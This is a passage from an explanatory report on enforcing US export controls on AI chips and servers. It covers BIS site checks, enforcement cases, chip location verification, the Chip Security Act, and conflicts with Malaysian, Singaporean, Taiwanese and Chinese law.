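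Keeping no records does not protect a company. BIS warns companies against "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff not to discuss where a product is going, and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a salesperson hears that servers will be sent on to Shenzhen, the company may be liable even if its compliance department does not.

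### Official visits

BIS carries out two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official visits a proposed buyer before BIS decides on the application, to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official checks on site whether the goods arrived and are still there.

Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates make many of these visits. They have no police powers abroad and need the host government's consent. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, so the officers cannot arrive unannounced.

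Since October 2022 BIS has penalized companies when their government blocks a check. After 60 days it can put the company on its Unverified List, which rules out license exceptions and requires the buyer to sign a statement before some other sales. After another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it penalizes companies that may have been willing to allow the check.

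In the early 2020s, BIS reported more than 1,000 checks a year on controlled goods of every kind. By 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Those numbers may have grown since, but BIS also has more work, because it now has to decide license applications for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One officer could hardly visit every applicant in those countries.

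### What a visit can establish

Suppose an officer visits a data center in Malaysia that bought 100 H100 servers. The officer can compare serial numbers with the seller's records, ask the operator to run a program that identifies the chips, and check whether the electricity bill fits the equipment. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas, so looking at the servers isn't enough. Running the program would expose a non-working replica even if its serial number were convincing, because the replica can't perform calculations.

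An officer who doesn't have time to test every server can test a random sample. If 10 of 100 servers are fakes, a sample of 5 has a 58% chance of including none of them. A sample of 20 reduces that chance to about 10%. These odds don't apply if the operator chooses which servers are tested.

A successful visit proves only where the servers were that day. The operator could ship them to China the following week, or truck them to a second data center and show them to another officer there. Recording every serial number would reveal that the same servers had been shown twice, but not that they had been shipped to China.

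A visit that fails to find the servers can be more useful to an investigator than one that finds them. The investigator may not learn where the servers went, but the buyer now has to account for its signed promise to keep them. A false statement to BIS is itself a violation, and it is often easier to prove than an illegal export.

### What BIS has to prove

If the servers turn up in Shanghai, BIS must still prove that they were subject to the EAR, that their classification required a license, and that a particular person sent them there without a license.

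Jurisdiction over an H100 server is fairly easy to prove. BIS can identify the chip, show that the foundry used US technology and rely on the worldwide foreign direct product rule. Jurisdiction over a slower processor is harder to prove because the rules for Russia and for some Entity List companies depend on what the seller knew. In those cases, BIS needs evidence of the seller's knowledge even to establish that US law applies.

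To classify a server, someone has to identify the chips inside it, and the shipping documents may not list them. Investigators can match the server's serial number to the manufacturer's parts list, but they have to open the case if someone has swapped the accelerators.

Evidence of the route a server took is often the weakest part of a case. A manufacturer's records may show that the server reached a warehouse in Malaysia, and a photograph may show it in Shanghai a year later. Investigators then need freight records, payment records or a witness to show who moved it.

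Whether BIS must also prove knowledge depends on what each person did. In the table's example, a Taiwanese assembler sold the server to a Malaysian company in 2025, when that sale ordinarily needed no license.

| Person | Conduct | Must BIS prove knowledge for a civil penalty? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese assembler | Sold the server to the Malaysian company | Yes, that it would go on to China | Emails and unresolved red flags |
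| Malaysian buyer | Sent it to Shanghai without a license | No | Freight records and serial numbers |
| Warehouse owner | Stored it on the way | Yes, of the planned violation | Instructions to remove the labels |
| Repair company | Later serviced it in Shanghai | Yes, of the past violation | Questions about its license history |

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, while in a civil case BIS only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

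BIS can prove knowledge without a confession, because knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, interprets the May 2025 documents as preparation for more cases of this kind. A company that ignored several of BIS's published red flags would struggle to argue that it had noticed nothing unusual.

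When Congress questioned Jensen Huang in December 2026, he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company hadn't known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. A dated warning followed by another sale would be much stronger evidence that Nvidia knew than the chips' arrival in China, which shows only that somebody diverted them.

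### General Prohibition Ten and used servers

Export controls can still restrict what people do with a smuggled server after the smuggler has sold it. General Prohibition Ten, in § 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. License exceptions do not override this prohibition.

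BIS based its 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips on this provision. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10* describes the guidance as covering advanced chips that Chinese companies developed. If a foundry made such a chip without a required license, a company that knowingly uses it commits its own violation, even if it bought the chip openly.

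The provision is a particular problem in the used market. Suppose a broker in Dubai offers a Norwegian university ten used H100 servers at half price. The university ordinarily needs no license to receive them. But if someone sent them to Dubai without a required license, and the university knows it, buying them is unlawful.

The university should ask for the original invoice, the serial numbers, the names of previous owners and any license. BIS treats an uncertain license history as a red flag in requests for repairs and upgrades as well as in sales. Another red flag is a request to service a machine that someone has altered for a more advanced use, for example by replacing its slower cards with H100s.

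If the university discovers the violation after the purchase, it can't solve the problem by switching the servers off, because storing them is also prohibited. Selling them would be worse. It can report the matter to BIS and ask for permission to keep, return or dispose of the servers. An innocent buyer could fairly object that a US agency gets to decide what happens to its equipment, but if second owners were allowed to keep smuggled servers, smugglers would have more reason to seek out such buyers.

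### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $374,000 (in 2025, adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For the sale of one $350,000 server, the maximum is $700,000. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which can be worse than a fine for a server builder that depends on advanced chips.

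A company that discovers its own violation can disclose it to BIS. The disclosure earns credit only if it arrives before the government learns of the same facts elsewhere. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, as revised in 2024, the starting amounts for a $10 million transaction would be:

| | Company disclosed it | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to $5 million | Up to $10 million |
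| Egregious case | Up to $10 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program. It treats a decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating factor. Disclosure does not prevent a criminal prosecution, so deciding whether to disclose is harder than the table suggests for a company whose managers knowingly broke the rules.

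Another bill would make it riskier for companies not to report their own violations. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate, a whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fine, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $250 million penalty, that is $25 million to $75 million. A warehouse manager who sees someone relabeling servers would have a strong reason to call BIS before the company does.

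### Seagate's disk drives

In April 2023 Seagate, an American disk drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without a license. BIS alleged 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, involving more than 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion.

The drives were foreign-made, but they fell under a foreign direct product rule that BIS had expanded for Huawei in August 2020, under footnote 1 of the Entity List. The rule covered them because of essential equipment used in Seagate's factories, including lasers that inspected the disks' surfaces, and the case did not depend on the drives' US content.

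According to BIS, Seagate looked only at the last stage of production when it should have considered the whole process. A drive could therefore be subject to the EAR because of a machine that had inspected one of its disks weeks before final assembly. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, which cast doubt on Seagate's reading of the rule. Seagate said it had believed the sales were lawful.

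The settlement let Seagate pay over five years, required audits and included a suspended denial of its export privileges. The penalty was about 27% of the value of the drives, far below the legal maximum.

### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly line

In February 2026, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip factory equipment, settled with BIS over ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, which it had sent to SMIC, China's leading foundry. BIS (2026) valued the illegal shipments at about $126 million, and the company paid the maximum penalty of $252 million.

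Applied Materials had built the chipmaking equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to China. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent the company a letter requiring a license for exports to SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, which BIS added to the Entity List that December. Applied Materials applied for licenses. While it waited, it moved the last part of production to its Korean subsidiary, a plan it had begun discussing in spring 2020. The day after the letter, a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

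Workers in Gloucester partly built each machine and sent it to Korea with nearly all the remaining parts, including foreign-made ones. Korean workers finished and tested it, though some modules were only stored there. The equipment then went to China, where SMIC added an enclosure and a loading unit that Applied Materials had shipped from Singapore.

The company's trade staff thought the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, which would have let them use the 25% de minimis rule. They relied heavily on the number of labor hours in Korea. But substantial transformation is a customs law test that does not appear in the EAR. BIS decided that the equipment was still American because production had begun in Massachusetts and almost everything needed to finish it came from there, so the de minimis rule did not apply.

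It is easy to confuse an AI server's origin for customs with its origin for export controls. Suppose a company in Texas installs accelerators in a server, then sends it to Mexico with the remaining parts to be installed there. Customs officials might treat the finished server as Mexican, but on BIS's reasoning it is still American for export control purposes. If a Mexican company instead buys accelerators from Texas and builds them into its own server with boards and cases from Asia, the server is foreign-made.

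BIS did not say how many foreign parts would change the result. It referred to work abroad involving "little or no" foreign content, which leaves a wide range of intermediate cases unresolved. Because the company settled, no court examined the reasoning.

BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rule but still charged it with 56 violations, 54 completed shipments and 2 attempts, because the charges did not require proof of knowledge. Besides paying the maximum civil penalty, the company had to complete two audits and accept a three-year suspended denial of its export privileges. The Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations without action, according to a Reuters report carried by TrendForce. The maximum penalty is hard to reconcile with an ordinary mistake, but the company's internal messages about keeping SMIC's business while the license applications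 were pending probably counted against it.

### Checking a chip's location from its response time

A chip that could prove its location would fill much of the gap between official visits. One method needs only an internet connection and a secret key inside the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

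Maximum distance = 300 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Dividing by 2 accounts for the signal traveling both ways. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip is not in China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

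Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the 900 kilometers to 600. The higher figure is safer, since a smuggler might use a radio link for part of the route.

Most errors make the chip seem farther away than it is, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays traffic and the chip needs time to produce its signature. If a reply from Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds because of congestion, the test shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometers of the server, a range that includes Shanghai. That reply doesn't show that anyone moved the chip. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

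The method needs much more precise timing near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometers from China, so a trusted server there would need a reply within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

A smuggler with a chip in Shanghai can make it appear to be in Malaysia by stealing its secret key, since a computer in Malaysia could then answer in the chip's place. Relaying the messages through Malaysia doesn't work, because the relay adds time. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. If a thousand chips in a data center normally report, it is suspicious when one stops, but that doesn't reveal where the chip is. The method also can't identify the user, so an H100 rented to a company in Beijing will pass every test as long as it stays in Malaysia.

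### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. At first customers could choose whether to install it. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool and would make the results available for Commerce Department audits. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

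The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, which is only a small part of the market. Megaspeed and its affiliates alone could have bought roughly that many. Nvidia can compare the chips that report with the chips it sold, but someone still has to find out why any are missing.

The announcement is in tension with the industry's position. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Foster concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The software is better evidence that Nvidia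 can at least identify a cooperative customer's country, but it doesn't show that the tool would work on a customer who tries to deceive it.

### The Chip Security Act

Foster's remarks concerned the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on covered chips before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad. Because the requirement covers transfers, it could apply to an older server when its owner sells it to another company in Malaysia, but not to a server whose owner and use stay the same.

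Senator Cotton's bill would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn of diversion or tampering, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study further security mechanisms and could later require them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders agreed in early December to keep the chip bill in the final defense bill. The final text was not yet public then, and neither chamber had voted on it.

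Much will depend on the draft's wording. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or "inventory monitoring", and Newsroom America reports that site inspections or a company's own attestation could also satisfy the draft. An attestation would add little, because much of the smuggling already relies on false statements from buyers. Response-time checks are harder to evade. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) describes a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found they are also the cheapest option.

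The bill would only locate chips, not disable any found in China. Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, which would require each advanced processor to check for a valid operating license before connecting.

#### Security and privacy

The main security objection is that a feature for checking a chip could also help attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location feature could compromise the systems that depend on these chips, including those of US allies. A flaw in a widely used signing program could expose many data centers at once.

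The risk depends on the design. A response-time check needs a signature and a clock, but not access to a customer's data or the power to shut down a chip. Foster's proposed operating license is riskier, because an attacker who took over the licensing system could stop chips from working.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says response-time checks would not enable government surveillance. The method partly supports this claim, because a reply in 6 milliseconds shows only that a chip is somewhere within a circle 1,800 kilometers wide. But Nvidia's tool also identifies which chips a customer has, and a record of every processor in a foreign data center would interest competitors and intelligence agencies. To protect privacy, the law would have to limit who can see the results and how long they can keep them.

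The Center for AI Safety also argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. That is plausible for Malaysia, where BIS requires licenses because of diversion. But under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would only recommend ways to make the controls more flexible, so a data center in Kuala Lumpur could install the tracking and still wait months for a license.

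## Foreign governments' rules and the conflict of laws

A company outside the United States has to obey local law as well as any US rules that apply to its products. A shipment that violates the EAR may also be a crime in the country it leaves, or it may be legal there. In China, a company can be liable for following the US rule.

### Malaysia's permit rule

In June 2025, AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). The trade ministry (MITI) said Malaysia was neutral on other countries' unilateral sanctions, but advised companies to follow foreign export controls to protect their business.

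A month later, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that, from 14 July 2025, anyone who exports these chips from Malaysia or moves them through the country needs a Malaysian permit. MITI used a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the Act's control list. The provision requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity".

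Malaysia's announcement refers to "all exports", but the catch-all provision applies only when a company knows or has grounds to suspect that the goods will be used for a restricted activity. The Act defines restricted activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction, so a smuggler could argue that training a chatbot in China is not covered. It is also unclear whether "US origin" includes American-designed chips made in Taiwan. Malaysia presumably meant to include them, because the rule would otherwise not cover most of the chips that concern the US government.

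Malaysia's permit rule does not cover a sale between two Malaysian companies or the rental of computing power to a company in Shanghai, although both can now need a US license. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company bought chips for its own data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). The next day his ministry, MITI, said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips (The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026)). Any chips re-exported before 14 July 2025 would not have needed the permit.

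#### The disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, Johari also announced a law that would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of imported graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers. Without serial numbers, officials could not match the chips to Nvidia's sales records.

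Malaysian data center operators will have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A change to BIS's performance limits could therefore change what they must declare to their own government. Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to send a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

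MITI does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in the same article said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. Some provide only a building and electricity for other companies' servers and may not know who uses the chips.

When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, a Malaysian ministry advised data centers not to host or serve them (The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). The ministry did not say that ignoring this advice would be an offense, but data centers have good reason to follow it. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The government also has a lot to lose, because data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved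 in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's customs service enforces the country's own list of strategic goods, which follows multilateral lists. It does not enforce unilateral US controls, so sending an H100 server to Shanghai without a US license is not automatically an offense in Singapore.

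Prosecutors in the Singapore server case charged the defendants with fraud, which can carry up to 20 years in prison. Fraud requires deception, so the charge would not apply to a supplier and buyer who both knew the servers were going to China, even though their US violation would be more serious. A company that lies on a customs declaration can commit a separate offense.

Taiwan requires permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and it keeps its own list of restricted buyers. It added Huawei and SMIC to that list in June 2025. A Taiwanese exporter that sends them controlled goods without a Taiwanese permit violates Taiwan's law, even if BIS has licensed the sale. The two governments' lists do not match exactly, so an exporter has to check both.

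| Conduct that violates US rules | Is it also a local offense? |
|---|---|
| Sending AI chips from Malaysia to China without a Malaysian permit | Probably, if the sender knew or had reason to suspect misuse |
| Selling an AI server to another Malaysian company without a US license | Not by itself |
| Renting too much computing power in Malaysia to Chinese companies | Not by itself |
| Lying to a supplier in Singapore about who will use a server | Yes, fraud |
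| Sending an AI server from Singapore to China without a US license | Only if Singapore's own controls cover it or someone lied |
| Sending controlled goods from Taiwan to Huawei without a Taiwanese permit | Yes |

### Whether the United States may regulate trade abroad

The United States bases its jurisdiction abroad on four principles of international law, according to a Chinese law article by Li (李), *论美国域外管辖*. These allow a state to regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its own nationals, foreign conduct that threatens its security, and a few crimes that every state may punish. When a Malaysian company ships a server from Malaysia to Shanghai, the United States has to justify its jurisdiction mainly by territory and security.

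Hardly any government disputes the premise of the territorial argument, that a country may decide which goods leave its territory and on what conditions. The United States argues that those conditions still apply after the goods leave. Otherwise, a buyer in Norway could send an American server on to Shanghai the day it arrived. An opponent can accept that the Norwegian buyer should keep its promises to the seller, but object when the US government penalizes a later owner who promised nothing.

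The foreign direct product rules also rest on the premise that US technology justifies jurisdiction in the same way as US goods. The European Community rejected this premise in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality and that their presence abroad gives the United States no jurisdiction over the people who hold them. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the US ban, because it found no basis in international law for applying the ban to a Dutch company. President Reagan lifted the pipeline controls that November.

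The objection is stronger against some of today's rules than others. An accelerator made in Arizona has an obvious connection to the United States, while a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China may be connected only through an inspection machine in the factory.

The US security argument does not depend on where the chip came from, because a foreign company's shipment that helps China's military harms the United States wherever it began. Governments have traditionally used this principle against conduct such as spying and counterfeiting their currency. Extending it to AI chips requires showing that they threaten US security and not just the commercial lead of US companies. That is easier to show when the buyer is a missile laboratory than when it is a retailer training a translation model, although BIS can answer that it often can't tell in advance how a buyer will use a chip.

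The United States can also reply that nobody has a right to buy its technology. This is a good defense of refusing to supply a company that ignores US rules, but it does not justify fining that company or imprisoning its managers.

US courts also impose some limits. Han (韩), in *美国法域外适用的司法实践及中国应对*, describes a presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad, and requirements for a sufficient connection and due process. The 2018 Act expressly covers re-exports, so the presumption is a bigger obstacle for BIS's controls on rented computing than for its controls on shipments. Han finds that foreign companies still struggle to predict how cases will end, partly because judges interpret statutes differently.

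Liao (廖), in *国内法域外适用及其应对*, considers lawsuits in the United States too slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed, and finds gaps in international law in many of the relevant areas. As a long-term solution, Liao proposes that other countries develop their own extraterritorial laws. China has done so in its April 2026 regulations. Article 4, translated in Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), asserts jurisdiction over foreign conduct with an "appropriate nexus" to China. Beijing therefore can't consistently object to all extraterritorial jurisdiction, only to claims based on too weak a connection.

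### China's blocking and anti-sanctions rules

China has built up several laws against foreign sanctions and export controls since 2020, as Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) recounts. Four matter most to a company that follows US chip rules:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Blocking Rules (2021) | The commerce ministry can order Chinese companies not to comply with foreign laws that improperly restrict their trade with third countries. |
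| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Chinese companies can sue anyone who helps carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. |
| Decree 834 (2026) | The government can investigate and penalize foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones. |
| Decree 835 (2026) | The justice ministry can declare a foreign measure improper, after which nobody may help carry it out. |

The Blocking Rules issued by China's Ministry of Commerce (*阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法*, 2021) require a Chinese company to report, within 30 days, any foreign restriction that interferes with its dealings with third countries. The US restriction on rented chips would fit the rules well, because it interferes with Chinese companies' dealings with Malaysia and other third countries.

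Under Decree 835, China can also add foreign companies to a Malicious Entity List if they help carry out an improper measure. According to Reed Smith (2026), the government can then freeze their assets in China, restrict their trade and investment, and deny their staff entry.

China has used these powers sparingly. It issued its first order under the Blocking Rules in May 2026, against US sanctions on five refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. In August the justice ministry used Decree 835 against European Union subsidy investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). Neither action concerned chips.

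The Chinese government has mostly responded to US chip controls with warnings. When BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US restrictions could violate Chinese law (Wang (2025), *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). It threatened countermeasures again after the November 2026 rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

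Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* describes a direct conflict between General Prohibition Ten, which bars the knowing use of unlawfully made chips, and Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A company faces this conflict if it cancels an order for Ascend chips and gives the US rule as its reason, but a company that simply prefers another chip can obey both laws.

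China also limits its own companies' purchases. By November 2025 it had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). It has since allowed some H200 purchases. A foreign seller can therefore face a lawsuit for not delivering chips that China might have stopped at the border.

### The 0.1% rare-earth rule

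Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. In October 2025, China announced that it would control certain foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of the product's value. It also claimed jurisdiction over products made abroad with specified Chinese rare-earth technology.

Tom's Hardware describes China's 0.1% test as applying to any technology that contains the controlled materials. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) says the foreign product also has to be on a Chinese list. If a factory in Japan made a $1,000 batch of listed magnets, one dollar's worth of controlled Chinese rare earths would be enough to require a Chinese license. Under the ordinary US de minimis rule, the batch would be subject to US controls only if it contained more than $250 of controlled US content.

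| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content | More than 25%, or 10% for a few destinations | 0.1% or more |
| What counts | US-origin parts that need a license for the destination | Listed rare earths from China |
| Technology rule for foreign-made products | Covers AI chips made with specified US technology, software or equipment | Covers listed products made with specified Chinese rare-earth technology |
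| Companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | Covered, but suspended through 10 January 2027 | Covered, but suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Status of the content and technology rules | In force | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The US foreign direct product rule for AI chips has no minimum content threshold, so the 0.1% threshold in China's rule does not by itself make that rule stricter.

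A Chinese spokesman presented the rule partly as a response to BIS's 50% ownership rule, which had appeared ten days earlier. China suspended its rule in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The truce expires the same day, so if the talks fail, both countries' suspended rules could return at almost the same time.

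### A Singapore assembler sued in China

Suppose a Singapore company agrees to sell ten servers with Taiwan-made H20s to a company in Shenzhen for $2 million. The chips are below the 3A090 limits, and the assembler finds no license requirement. In the contract, the parties choose Singapore law and arbitration in Singapore.

Before delivery, BIS sends the assembler a letter that brings the servers under the EAR and requires a license for this buyer. BIS then refuses the application. The assembler returns the deposit and keeps the servers. The buyer pays another supplier $2.6 million for similar ones and sues the assembler in a Chinese court for the extra $600,000.

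A Shanghai Maritime Court decision suggests that the buyer could win. A Singaporean shipping company had agreed to carry surveillance equipment to Panama for the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, which made the equipment and is on the Entity List. The carrier later returned the cargo to Shanghai, citing the risk of US penalties. The court awarded the subsidiary the full value of the cargo plus interest, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

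The court held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law overrides a contract's choice of Singapore law and that compliance with US export controls does not excuse a breach. HSF Kramer explains that this applied even though the US had not ordered the carrier to return the cargo, because acting out of fear of US penalties was enough. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, which gives it more weight in later cases.

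The assembler could argue that it had a direct instruction from BIS, while the carrier was only being cautious. That would probably help little in a Chinese court, because the law forbids companies to carry out such instructions. An argument about the type of US rule might do better, since a performance limit that applies to 22 countries is less clearly discriminatory than a letter naming one Chinese buyer.

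The assembler's contract could also have made delivery conditional on any required US license. Chinese courts tend to respect export control clauses that fall outside China's own sanctions laws, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), but those laws probably cover this dispute. The arbitration clause may not keep the case out of China, since a Nanjing court accepted a similar case in 2024 despite such a clause.

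#### Collecting the money

In the Nanjing case, a Swiss company stopped paying a Chinese shipbuilder that the US had sanctioned. Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework* explains that the shipbuilder got its money largely because the Swiss company had valuable assets in China and did not contest the court's jurisdiction. The Swiss company put up $14 million to get a ship released, and the court paid the settlement from that money.

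If the Singapore assembler has no assets in China, the buyer would have to ask a court outside China to enforce the judgment. *我国反制裁追偿诉讼制度面临的挑战与应对* (Liu 刘, 2023) identifies this as a weakness of such lawsuits. A Singapore court might refuse to enforce it if the assembler had agreed only to arbitration and never took part in the Chinese case.

| Assembler's choice | Risk in the United States | Risk in China |
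|---|---|---|
| Deliver without a license | A civil penalty of up to $4 million, possible prosecution and loss of chip supplies | None from this buyer |
| Refuse, with assets in China | None | Paying $600,000 plus interest, and possible government countermeasures |
| Refuse, with no assets in China | None | A judgment that may be hard to collect, and trouble doing business there later |

For most assemblers, refusing is cheaper because they can't build AI servers without chips that BIS controls. The decision is harder for a company with a large factory in China, which could lose far more than $600,000 if the Chinese government froze its assets. Under Decree 835, only Chinese citizens and organizations may apply for permission to follow a foreign measure that China has declared improper. The assembler's Chinese subsidiary could therefore apply, but the Singapore company that received BIS's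 letter could not.
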